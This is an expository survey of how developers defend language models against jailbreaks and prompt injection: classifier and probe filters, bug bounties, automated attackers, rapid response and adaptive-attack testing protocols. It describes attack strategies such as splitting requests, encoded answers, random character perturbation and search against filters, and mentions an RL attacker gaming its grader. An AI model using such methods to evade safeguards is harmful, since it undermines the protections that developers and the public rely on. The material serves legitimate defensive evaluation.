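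In the public demonstration, nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. An automatic grader helped the attackers by telling them at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try the instructions. It also helped them that Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week, though it could have updated them in normal use. Still, the few hundred participants did find a universal jailbreak within a week.

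The programmer Simon Willison objected to the focus on universal jailbreaks, since an attack that works on only some of the questions also exposes a gap. Sharma and colleagues answer this kind of objection with a simple model of a project with many steps, in which someone using an unguarded model has a 95% chance of completing each step. Extrapolating from their most successful red-teamer, they assume that the guarded model gives a full answer 60% of the time and a partial answer, which lowers the chance to 50%, the rest of the time. The chance per step is then 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.77. Over 30 steps, the chance of finishing the project is about 21% with the unguarded model and 0.04% with the guarded one. The calculation is only illustrative and treats the steps as independent. A universal jailbreak would remove most of the protection, because it works on nearly all the steps.

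### Classifying the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's next system and two kinds of attack the researchers had found on the old one. In the first, the attacker splits a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces and has the model reassemble them. In the second, the attacker gets the model to answer in a code that makes sense only to someone who has read the prompt. Both exploit the old system's use of separate classifiers to check the prompt and the response in isolation.

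These attacks also make the model less useful. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack of this kind and to 49% under another. The researchers were worried by this difference because it suggests that someone could find a disguise that reduces accuracy even less.

They first replaced the two old classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which judges the response together with the prompt. It was more robust but needed 50% more compute. They then added a smaller classifier that screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to the larger classifier, so its false alarms use some compute but don't cause refusals. If the small classifier uses a third as much compute as the large one and escalates 10% of traffic, the pair uses 0.33 + 0.10, or about 43%, of the compute needed to run the large classifier on all traffic. Newer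 models and better engineering reduced compute even further.

### Probes on internal activations

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. The main model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every token. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to score how harmful the exchange looks. Because the main model computes the activations anyway, the probe adds almost no computation. For an open model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion weights.

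The difficulty is that the training labels apply to whole conversations. Suppose two conversations begin with the same harmless chemistry question, and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% on the shared opening, since half the examples that start that way carry the label "harmful". The researchers therefore average the raw scores over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position:

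$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t w_t\,\mathrm{BCE}\big(y,\sigma(\bar z_t)\big),\qquad w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t/\tau}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s/\tau}}$$

z̄_t is the averaged score, y is the label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless), BCE is a standard measure of error for yes-or-no predictions, and τ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Positions with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless without a penalty. A confident false alarm in a harmless conversation gets a large weight and a large penalty.

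On about 7,000 saved exchanges from earlier red-teaming, the probe did almost as well as a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The two together did better than either alone because they tended to make different mistakes. In the final system, which guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic. The system then decides using a weighted sum of the two scores, with 55% of the weight on the probe and 45% on the classifier.

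The table compares the four designs. A high-risk jailbreak is a single attack that gets answers to at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Design | Compute (old design = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-teaming attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
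| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final design clearly saves compute, adding roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4, according to Anthropic. The fall in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own version of the old design had a rate of only 0.073%, and both intermediate designs refused less than the final one.

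The evidence on robustness is encouraging but limited. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found no universal jailbreak. However, at the old design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, and would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Only red-teamers in the later campaign received practice questions with their grading rubrics, which should have made their work easier, so the counts may understate the improvement.

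According to a footnote in the paper, nobody in the bounty found a universal jailbreak for the third design, but experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Their success weakens the case further.

### Bounties against automated attackers

Anthropic now runs a permanent bounty on its biology filters. According to its *Risk Report* (February 2026), the company pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and the program has had more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025. OpenAI ran a similar bounty for GPT-5.5. Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) reports a $25,000 prize for one prompt that gets all five biology questions answered from a new chat. The two companies define a universal jailbreak differently, so their results are hard to compare. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security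 Guardrails* reports that Anthropic is working on a standard definition with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others.

Bounties mostly measure what people can do by hand, and automated attackers have begun to do better. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes an automated search that got past Constitutional Classifiers with 660,000 queries for $330, and past GPT-5's input classifier with 800,000 queries for $210. But a developer that watches for accounts that repeatedly set off its filters has a good chance of noticing that many queries. AISI and its American counterpart also built a system that turned a weak jailbreak of Anthropic's safeguards into a universal one, and Anthropic used the result to improve the safeguards.

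In October 2026, Anthropic compared its automated attacker with the participants in its bounties between April and September. The comparison covered eight biology questions and three generations of filters, or 24 combinations. The automated attacker beat the best human submission in 23 of them and tied in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had run for weeks or months. The comparison was made question by question, so it doesn't show how many of the attacks were universal. The results do mean that a bounty in which nobody succeeds is weak evidence that a filter would withstand a well-equipped attacker.

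Tests of other recent models support the same conclusion. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the American security think tank CNAS, reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 within six hours. Bansal reports in *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 Ships Tiered Cyber Safeguards* that an outside bounty of more than 1,000 hours found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, whose filters also cover cyberattacks. However, SC Media reports that AISI found a jailbreak within a few hours that worked on single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI warned that its testing time did not measure how robust the safeguards were.

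### Rapid response

If every filter eventually fails, developers need to repair filters quickly as well as make them strong. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested how well a developer could block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing one example. A language model summarises the strategy in the example, then writes variants of it for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 per strategy. The developer retrains the input filter on these variants together with harmless requests. Attacks that only reword one strategy are a problem in ordinary adversarial training, but they are useful here because the developer is trying to block that strategy in all its forms.

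The researchers tested this with six kinds of jailbreak and three models from 2024 or earlier. After one example of each kind, the retrained filter cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions, such as the same trick with a different code, by a factor of more than 15. The average success rate across both groups was 12% when the filter was trained on only the original examples, and about 1.3% when it was trained on the full set of variants. Refusals of harmless requests hardly rose. A cheaper method, in which a model writes text patterns to block, worked well on repeated attacks but much less well on altered ones.

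Peng and colleagues chose the altered versions themselves, and they leave open what would happen if attackers knew about the method and designed attacks around it. Rapid response also begins only after an attack has succeeded. Hardening a model in advance is meant to prevent that first success, but the developer has to anticipate the attack. Which is better depends on how much damage one successful attack can do. Anthropic's *Risk Report* argues that a non-expert would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon, so a jailbreak that works for only a few days should be of limited use. The company acknowledges that someone might instead get a complete plan in one session.

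As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no publicly available universal jailbreak since it upgraded its filters in May 2025. Red-teamers had reported some privately, and Anthropic had fixed all but the latest, though the repairs took longer than it had hoped. It has given less priority to searching past conversations for jailbreaks because it found the results hard to act on. Peng and colleagues' method assumes that the developer can find successful attacks after the fact, so Anthropic now depends heavily on people who report them.

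The most public test came in June 2026, when researchers at Amazon and elsewhere reported a jailbreak of Fable 5. The US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew it from the public. By early July, Anthropic had restored access with a new classifier that, according to ThreatCluster's *Anthropic Launches Cyber Jailbreak Severity Framework for Fable 5 Safeguards* (2026), blocked more than 99% of attempts to use the reported method. A new classifier is evidently quick to train, but the 99% figure applies only to an attack Anthropic already knew about.

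### Harms that are easy and hard to define

Filters work best when developers can say what is forbidden and few people have a legitimate need for it. Weapons that could kill thousands of people nearly meet both conditions, but Anthropic still exempts some customers, including up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company. Filters also have to be switched on, and The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they were off for those chats for eleven months.

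Cybersecurity requests are harder to classify, because a defender and a criminal may both ask a model to find a flaw in a program. SecurityBrief UK describes how Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. Fable 5 passes flagged requests to Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, instead of refusing them. Anthropic said this affected fewer than 5% of sessions, but Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that it happened to his routine defensive work. Anthropic's restrictions on Claude Opus 5 are narrower. NeuralTrust reports that the model is allowed to look for flaws in source code but not in compiled programs, and that a probe and a classifier enforce the rule in sequence. Much of the earlier over-refusal apparently added very little safety, since the filters were triggered in 5% of cases on one benchmark,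 down from 42%, with little change in measured robustness, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Claude Opus 5*.

A filter for weapons or malware would let the stranger's email about lunch reach an agent, because the email contains no forbidden content. The problem is that the user never asked for the booking. Some developers sell filters that detect planted instructions instead, but Nasr and colleagues bypassed several of them. Content filters can still hinder attacks by an agent's own user. After about two days, AISI extended its Fable 5 jailbreak to malicious tasks with several tool calls, but it did not get the model to complete a long malicious task.

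## How to test a defence against an attacker who adapts to it

Most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues bypassed had looked strong in their developers' own tests. The developers had usually tried a fixed list of old attacks, or a general-purpose search not tailored to the defence. Such tests leave out the advantage real attackers get from moving second. Once a defence is released, attackers can study it, try things and keep whatever works. The min-max formula for adversarial training has the same order, since the attacker looks for the worst input against weights the developer has already chosen.

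Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adaptive attack as one designed after the developers have completely specified the defence. The attacker may use full knowledge of the defence and is restricted only by the threat model. If the developers then change the defence, they need a new attack on the new version. Developers have a harder task than attackers, because they have to show that no attack succeeds, while an attacker needs to find only one that does.

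### Image defences that only hid the gradient

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences for image classifiers from papers that a leading machine-learning conference had accepted in 2018. The developers of each defence claimed that it resisted attackers with full access to the network. Seven worked mainly by spoiling the gradient, the information that PGD follows to find a damaging change. The damaging changes still existed, but PGD couldn't find them.

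One defence, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. For example, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to classify a picture, but replaced it with a smooth function when they computed the gradient. The developers had combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 pictures. The new attack reduced that to 30%, below the 47% that Mądry and colleagues' network kept with adversarial training alone. The developers had trained against an attack that was too weak.

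Another defence resized and padded each picture at random. Its developers thought an attack that covered all the random choices would be "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many random choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero. Of the nine defences they studied, they broke six completely and one partly. They couldn't weaken the claims for the other two, both forms of adversarial training.

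They also listed five warning signs that a defence is hiding its gradient:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attack that doesn't use the gradient does better than one that does.
- Random guessing finds successes that the gradient search missed.
- Allowing larger changes doesn't raise the success rate.
- Allowing unlimited changes doesn't raise it to 100%.

Thermometer encoding showed the second sign, since attack images computed on a different network cut its accuracy to 67%, when a direct attack had supposedly left it at 80%. Other researchers began to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs don't cover every way of hiding a gradient, so passing the checklist doesn't prove that a defence is sound.

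### Adaptive tests that were not adaptive enough

By 2020, nearly every new image defence came with an adaptive test, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) picked 13 recent defences from leading conferences and got past all of them. Many developers had tested their defence with an unmodified attack that had broken an earlier one. Others had designed their attack to maximise a score that didn't track success, so even a perfect search would have failed. Tramèr and colleagues' attacks were consistently simpler than the developers' own, and often targeted only the one or two components that mattered. Twelve of the 13 development teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other didn't reply.

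No single attack would have broken all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated. But Croce and Hein (2020) showed in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that part of the work can be automated. Their AutoAttack combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, a gradient attack that searches for the smallest change that fools the network, and an attack that makes up to 5,000 queries without using gradients. The tester has no settings to choose, which matters because a badly chosen setting can weaken an attack and make the defence look stronger than it is.

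The usual loss function can have the same effect. If a network gives the correct class a probability very close to 1, the computer rounds the gradient to zero and PGD has nothing to follow. Croce and Hein found a published network with this problem. Dividing all its output scores by a constant changed none of its decisions, but was enough to make the attack work. They therefore proposed a loss that such scaling can't affect:

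$$\text{loss} = \frac{w - c}{s_1 - s_3}$$

Here c is the network's score for the correct class, w is its highest score for any wrong class, and s₁ and s₃ are its highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying every score by ten multiplies both the top and bottom of the fraction by ten, so its value stays the same.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Almost every model was less accurate than its developers had reported, 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for every new defence, but still expected developers to design their own attacks. Similarly, the RobustBench leaderboard lists each model's accuracy under AutoAttack beside the best known figure, which can come from a stronger attack, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022).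 *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) still uses AutoAttack.

### Why language models have no AutoAttack

AutoAttack depends on an agreed limit on how much each pixel can change, a correct label for each picture, and gradients that take little compute. Text has no agreed limit on changes, and harmful answers have no fixed label. Gradient attacks on text are also slow. Nasr and colleagues count 256,000 queries (500 steps of 512 queries each) for GCG to refine a string of only 20 tokens.

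Rando and colleagues describe two more obstacles to testing defences. Testers often use a language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and a defence may use a similar model as a filter. In the extreme case, a defence could block everything the judge would classify as harmful and get a perfect score, even if it let through harmful outputs that the judge missed. Companies also update commercial models without announcing it, so two research groups may test different systems under the same name.

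Language model researchers therefore went back to fixed lists of attacks and generic searches with small compute budgets. Nasr and colleagues consider this worse than how researchers tested image classifiers a decade earlier. One early warning was *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025), which reported bypassing eight defences, with success rates above 50% against each.

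### The Attacker Moves Second

Nasr and colleagues, whose team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, made the broadest test of this kind. Their paper appeared in 2025 and then at USENIX Security 2026, a leading security conference. The 12 defences fall into four groups:

- Prompting defences add wording around the untrusted text. Spotlighting uses special markers to separate it from trusted text, prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after it, and RPO searches for a wording that prevents harmful answers.
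- Trained defences are circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta-SecAlign.
- Filters are separate classifiers that look for attacks. The four in the study were Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor.
- Secret-knowledge defences rely on something the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the untrusted text, and raises the alarm if the model fails. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one, and raises the alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls again.

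All the attacks follow the same loop. The attacker proposes candidates, scores them against the defended system, selects the promising ones and updates its method before the next round. Against the email assistant, the attacker would draft several messages, see how close each came to booking the lunch, and use the best as the starting point for new drafts.

The researchers ran this loop with four kinds of attacker. The gradient attacker was GCG. The RL attacker was a model without safety training that received the method section of the defence's paper, made five attempts per session and learned by GRPO from 32 sessions on each task. In the evolutionary search, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote earlier attempts, with a limit of 800 queries. A critic model scored each attempt from 1 to 10, because a plain yes or no would have reduced the search to guesswork. The human attackers were more than 500 people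 who competed for $20,000 in prizes.

The table shows the share of test cases in which attacks succeeded. MELON and the prompting defences and filters on AgentDojo were applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The static figure for Meta-SecAlign comes from its developers.

| Defence | Adaptive attacker | Static attacks | Adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Search | 28% | 99% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Search | 21% | 95% |
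| RPO | RL | – | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | RL | – | 100% |
| StruQ | RL | – | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign | Search | 2% | 96% |
| Protect AI | Search | 15% | 90% |
| PromptGuard | Search | 26% | 94% |
| PIGuard | Search | 0% | 71% |
| Model Armor | Search | 28% | 90% |
| MELON | Search | 0% | 89% |

The test for Data Sentinel measures whether an attacker can switch the model from one task to another, such as from judging a text's mood to spotting spam, so its results don't fit the table. The RL attacker got past the detector every time, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

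A low success rate for a static attack can be due to the model rather than the defence. Nasr and colleagues cite rates as low as 1% for spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, but only on models that already resisted the static attack. With no defence, the static attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, but the search succeeded in 75% of scenarios. PIGuard resisted attack best in the table, but it cut the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

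MELON's results help to separate the effect of knowing a defence from the effect of repeated attempts. With Llama 3.3 70B as the agent, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, it looked for injections that took effect only in the first run, and the success rate rose to 95%. Repeated attempts were therefore enough to succeed in most cases, and knowing the design cut the failure rate from 24% to 5%.

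### People against the search

The search succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and people attempted, while the people together succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the people, because hundreds of them could try each scenario while the search ran only once. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

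The competitors saw the agent's reasoning and tool calls, but nobody told them that a defence might be present. They were iterative-adaptive but not defence-adaptive attackers, so they might have done even better with full information. Since the study, which is from 2025, GPT-Red has beaten human red-teamers in scenarios from a public competition, and Anthropic's automated attacker has beaten or equalled the best human submissions to its bounties. People may still find kinds of attack that a program would never generate, but they may no longer be better than automated attackers overall.

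### What the study can't settle

Nasr and colleagues tested each defence on roughly the benchmark its developers had used, with whichever attacks seemed most promising, so the results can't be used to rank the defences. The attack success rate was 100% against circuit breakers, tested on harmful requests, and 71% against PIGuard, tested on agent hijacking, but circuit breakers aren't necessarily the weaker defence. The AgentDojo results also come from only 80 scenarios.

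The researchers set a generous computing budget because they wanted to know whether someone could break each defence, not how much computing that would take. The search rarely needed all 800 of its allowed queries. Successful attacks against the defences on Gemini 2.5 Pro took a median of 14 to 46 queries, depending on the defence. But the search sometimes used information that an outsider would lack, such as a filter's confidence score.

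In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) object that people often helped to produce these attacks, which makes the results hard to reproduce or extend. They instead use an automatic attacker that is cheap to run, makes six rounds of revisions and gets feedback only on whether its injections worked. It is given the general types of defence but not which one is in use. Against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, it raised the success rate from zero to 28.0%. On Gemini 2.5 Flash it reached only 4.6%, compared with the 71% that Nasr and colleagues got on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models differ, but testing with a standard attacker like this probably underestimates what a determined one can do. It could still serve as a minimum test, as AutoAttack does for images.

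### How defenders have replied

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct reply. Its team includes two developers of Meta-SecAlign and one of Nasr's co-authors. They accept that adaptive attacks break Meta-SecAlign and attribute this to two features of its training. It used only weak, static attacks, and it kept the model close to the undefended model's response to an attacked input, which is the behaviour the developers wanted to remove. SecPO instead keeps the model close to the undefended model's response once the injection is removed, and trains on attacks found by a search of up to 240 attempts each.

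Chen and colleagues then ran Nasr and colleagues' search with the same settings on the same 80 AgentDojo scenarios. The search succeeded in 78.8% of them against a version of Meta-SecAlign based on Qwen3.6-27B, and in seven (8.8%) against SecPO. The low success rate against SecPO is surprising because that model trained on stored attacks that the researchers had computed against a much smaller model, and training on stored attacks had done badly in earlier experiments. The researchers evaluated SecPO carefully, holding out attack methods and domains from training and training a separate PISmith attacker for each model. But the main attacks are existing methods that were not designed around SecPO, and Tramèr and colleagues found that developers who reused old attacks often missed weaknesses.

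*SecOPD* (2026) reports a similar improvement. A separately trained PISmith attacker succeeded on 94.0% of examples against Meta-SecAlign and 9.0% against SecOPD. *PIPETTE* (He et al.) reports that an evolutionary search still hijacked 30% of tasks against SecOPD, but the two papers' tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

Readers can infer little about a test's strength from the word "adaptive". *SecOPD* also describes a "basic adaptive" attack that succeeded only 5.5% of the time against the same Meta-SecAlign model that PISmith broke almost every time. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, six adaptive attacks had average success rates of 12.5% and 5.0% against Meta-SecAlign on two small models. A reader who saw only these three figures would think Meta-SecAlign fairly robust.

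Other defences limit what the agent can do instead of training the model to recognise attacks. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences and found that these system-level ones held up best, though one of them, ROPE, is partly their own work. Another, CaMeL, was the most effective overall but caused the largest loss of usefulness on four of the five models. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a preliminary test of one such defence, in which static attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive attacks 2.6%.

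### A protocol for adaptive testing

These successes and failures suggest a test with nine steps:

1. Fix the threat model, and state a claim that a test could refute. For the email assistant, the claim might be that an outsider who can write one email, and can try 800 drafts on his own copy, gets the lunch booked in fewer than 5% of scenarios. Without such a claim, developers can dismiss any successful attack as unfair.
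2. Give the attackers the complete design, including code and hidden prompts. Secrets leak, and a defence that depends on them may fail as soon as they do. Nasr and colleagues recommend telling human red-teamers about the defence too, which they didn't do in their own competition.
3. Run several families of attack and tune each one to the defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) recalls how detectors that read a model's internal activations fell to attacks that sought a harmful answer and harmless-looking activations at the same time. Coding assistants can now do some of this tuning. In *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, a 2025 workshop paper, they read the code of three defences, worked out the hidden assumptions and wrote attacks that raised success rates by up to 50–60%.
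4. Count a scenario as broken if any of the attacks breaks it. If one attack breaks half the scenarios and another breaks the other half, each alone suggests 50% robustness, but an attacker who can use both will always succeed. The set should include the old static attacks, because AutoDojo's revised injections sometimes did worse than the ones it started from.
5. Raise the budget until the success rate levels off, then restart the search from somewhere else. A search may level off because it is stuck. Nasr and colleagues' search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries, but its results varied so much between runs that they expected restarts to find more.
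6. Freeze the defence and train a new attacker against it from scratch. As in the Go experiment, an old attacker may know only strategies that the defence has already learned to resist. If the developers change the defence afterwards, they have to repeat this step.
7. Keep whole classes of attack and whole domains out of training. In *LocalAlign* (2026), simple attacks succeeded 1.44% of the time against Meta-SecAlign on familiar kinds of data, but 45.0% of the time on questions about research papers. Slightly adapted versions reached 56.0%.
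8. Add human attackers, and have people read the successes. The people may find a kind of attack that no program tried, and reading the successes catches errors in the grader. In one of Nasr and colleagues' experiments, the RL attacker could choose the phrase it had to make the model say. It earned high scores by repeating a string until the model echoed it, which revealed nothing about the defence.
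9. Publish the code, the model version, the budget and the attacks that failed, so that others can repeat the test and improve on it. Tramèr and colleagues suspect that developers kept designing weak tests partly because earlier papers had shown only the final, successful attack and not how the researchers found it.

People disagree most about the budget in step 5. Athalye and colleagues argue that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a defence more robust. That is reasonable when the claim is that nobody can break the defence. But OpenAI and others aim to make attacks require more resources, so they need to measure how much an attack requires. A developer with that aim should report the attack's success rate at each budget, not just one.

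### What a failed attack shows

A successful attack refutes a specific claim, but the defence may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues, for example, think filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. A failed attack is harder to interpret, because it counts as evidence only if the same attack would probably have succeeded against a weak defence. Testers should therefore first run the attack on the undefended model. Chen and colleagues did this, and their three main attacks succeeded on 98% to 100% of instruction-following examples without a defence. The later failures of these attacks against SecPO are therefore evidence of its robustness. The PISmith runs in *RAISED* are much weaker evidence, because the attacker never succeeded and so never learned.

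Even when a good attack fails, testers can draw only a limited conclusion. If it fails in all of 80 randomly chosen scenarios, its true success rate in scenarios of that kind could still be almost 4%. A different attacker might do far better, and testing the same attack in more scenarios would not show that.

The structure of some systems guarantees that certain attacks will fail, so the evidence for their robustness doesn't depend on how hard anyone searched for an attack. A plan-then-execute agent, for example, chooses its tool calls before it reads any untrusted text, so a stranger's email can't add a calendar booking to a plan for summarising the inbox. Nasr and colleagues left such defences out of their study because the attacks were certain to fail in most of their scenarios. But the guarantee covers only tasks that the agent can plan in advance. If the user asks it to do everything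 on a to-do list stored on a web page, the agent has to read the page before it knows what to do.

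## Measuring attack success: attempts, graders and usefulness

Suppose a tester sends the email assistant 10,000 planted messages, 100 in each of 100 scenarios, and 100 of them get the lunch into the calendar. The success rate per attempt is 1%. The 100 successes might all come from one scenario, or there might be one in each. To tell these cases apart, testers also report success per scenario within k attempts, which is the share of scenarios where at least one of the first k attempts works. With k = 100, that share is 1% in the first case and 100% in the second.

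A resistance rate means little without the number of attempts the attacker was allowed. The attack resistance rate after k attempts, ARR@k, is the share of scenarios in which none of the first k attempts succeeds. Kurakin and colleagues report that Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, had an ARR@150 of 87% against their strongest attacker, but the rate fell to 66% when the attacker could use its full budget of up to 320 attempts.

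### From one attempt to many

If every attempt succeeds with the same probability p, and no attempt affects another, then

$$P(\text{at least one success in } k \text{ attempts}) = 1-(1-p)^k$$

because (1−p)ᵏ is the chance that all k attempts fail. OpenAI's figure of 0.05% per attempt for direct injections against GPT-5.6 Sol looks negligible, but at that rate an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts would succeed at least once 39% of the time.

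This calculation assumes that every scenario is equally hard. An average success rate of 1% per attempt could mean that each of 100 scenarios breaks on 1% of attempts, in which case about 63 of them will have broken after 100 attempts on each. It could also mean that one scenario always breaks and the other 99 never do, in which case only one will have broken, however many attempts the attacker makes.

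Real requests fall somewhere in between. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, describe the spread of success rates across requests with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1. They make n attempts at each request, fit the curve, and forecast the share of requests broken after a larger number of attempts, N:

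$$\text{ASR@}N \approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

ASR@n is the share of requests broken within n attempts, and α comes from the fitted curve. A small α means many requests have success rates close to zero, so the share left unbroken shrinks slowly. For example, if half the requests break within 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 75%.

The researchers tested this on 159 harmful requests with three attacks, two models and two graders. Forecasts for 1,000 attempts, based on 100, were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which applied the formula for independent attempts to each request's observed success rate, was off by 12.04 points. It usually underestimated success, because if all 100 attempts at a request fail, its estimated success rate is zero for any number of attempts.

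The number of attempts can also change which attack looks best. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering the letters of a request worked less often on the first attempt than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write adversarial suffixes. After 15 attempts, the random changes had succeeded on more requests than ADV-LLM.

These formulas don't describe an adaptive attacker, whose later attempts depend on the results of earlier ones. Its chance of success may rise as it learns about the defence, or later attempts may add almost nothing because the search is stuck. Testers can't work out the search's success rate from the first attempt, so they have to run the whole search.

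Even attempts that don't adapt have to differ from one another. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the difference can come only from randomness in the attack or randomness in the model or defence. If neither is random, 1,000 attempts are the same attempt 1,000 times. When the attempts do differ, testers can store M of them for each scenario and calculate exactly how often a random selection of N would contain a success:

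$$\text{success within } N = 1-\binom{M-s}{N}\Big/\binom{M}{N}$$

Here s is the number of stored attempts that succeeded, and the fraction is the share of possible selections that contain only failures. With four successes among 100 stored attempts, a random selection of ten would include at least one success about 35% of the time. Averaging this probability over all scenarios gives the per-scenario rate for any N up to M, without running new attacks.

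### Success under repeated sampling

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) published the best-known measurements of how success grows with the number of attempts, in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*. Their attack randomly changes the capitalisation of a request, scrambles some of its characters and adds typing errors. It repeats this, without using the results of earlier attempts, until the model gives a harmful answer or the attempts run out. They ran it on 159 requests from HarmBench with up to 10,000 attempts each.

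A single plain request to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model in 2024, succeeded 0.6% of the time. An attack that repeatedly sent altered versions of each request succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000. It also succeeded on 52% of requests to a Llama model with circuit breakers. When the researchers resent an altered request that had worked, it worked again only about 20% of the time, so many successes depended partly on luck in the model's sampling.

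For many models, the growth roughly followed a power law:

$$-\log(\text{ASR}) = aN^{-b}$$

The constants a and b depend on the model. The two results for Claude imply that b is about 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts multiplies −log(ASR) by about 0.53. The curve through those two points gives a success rate of 62% at 1,000 attempts and would reach about 88% at 100,000. Hughes and colleagues fitted the law to the first 1,000 attempts and forecast the final success rates, at 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts were off by 4.6 percentage points on average, and were consistently too low for models on which the attack's final success rate was high.

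*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) offers a possible explanation. In its model, each request has its own level of difficulty, and each random change makes it easier or harder to get an answer. The exponent rises slowly with the number of attempts, so a law fitted to early attempts underestimates later success. The model forecast results at 10,000 attempts using data from at most 100. However, Biroli tested it on small open-weight models, mostly by adding noise to their embeddings, which an attacker without access to a model's internals can't do. Whichever curve is right, a low success rate after 100 attempts doesn't show that the rate will stay low.

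Two attacks are comparable only if they get the same number of attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for GCG. The earlier paper's method got 392 responses per request and succeeded if at least one was harmful, while GCG got one response. An attack that works 1% of the time will succeed at least once in 392 attempts in 98% of cases.

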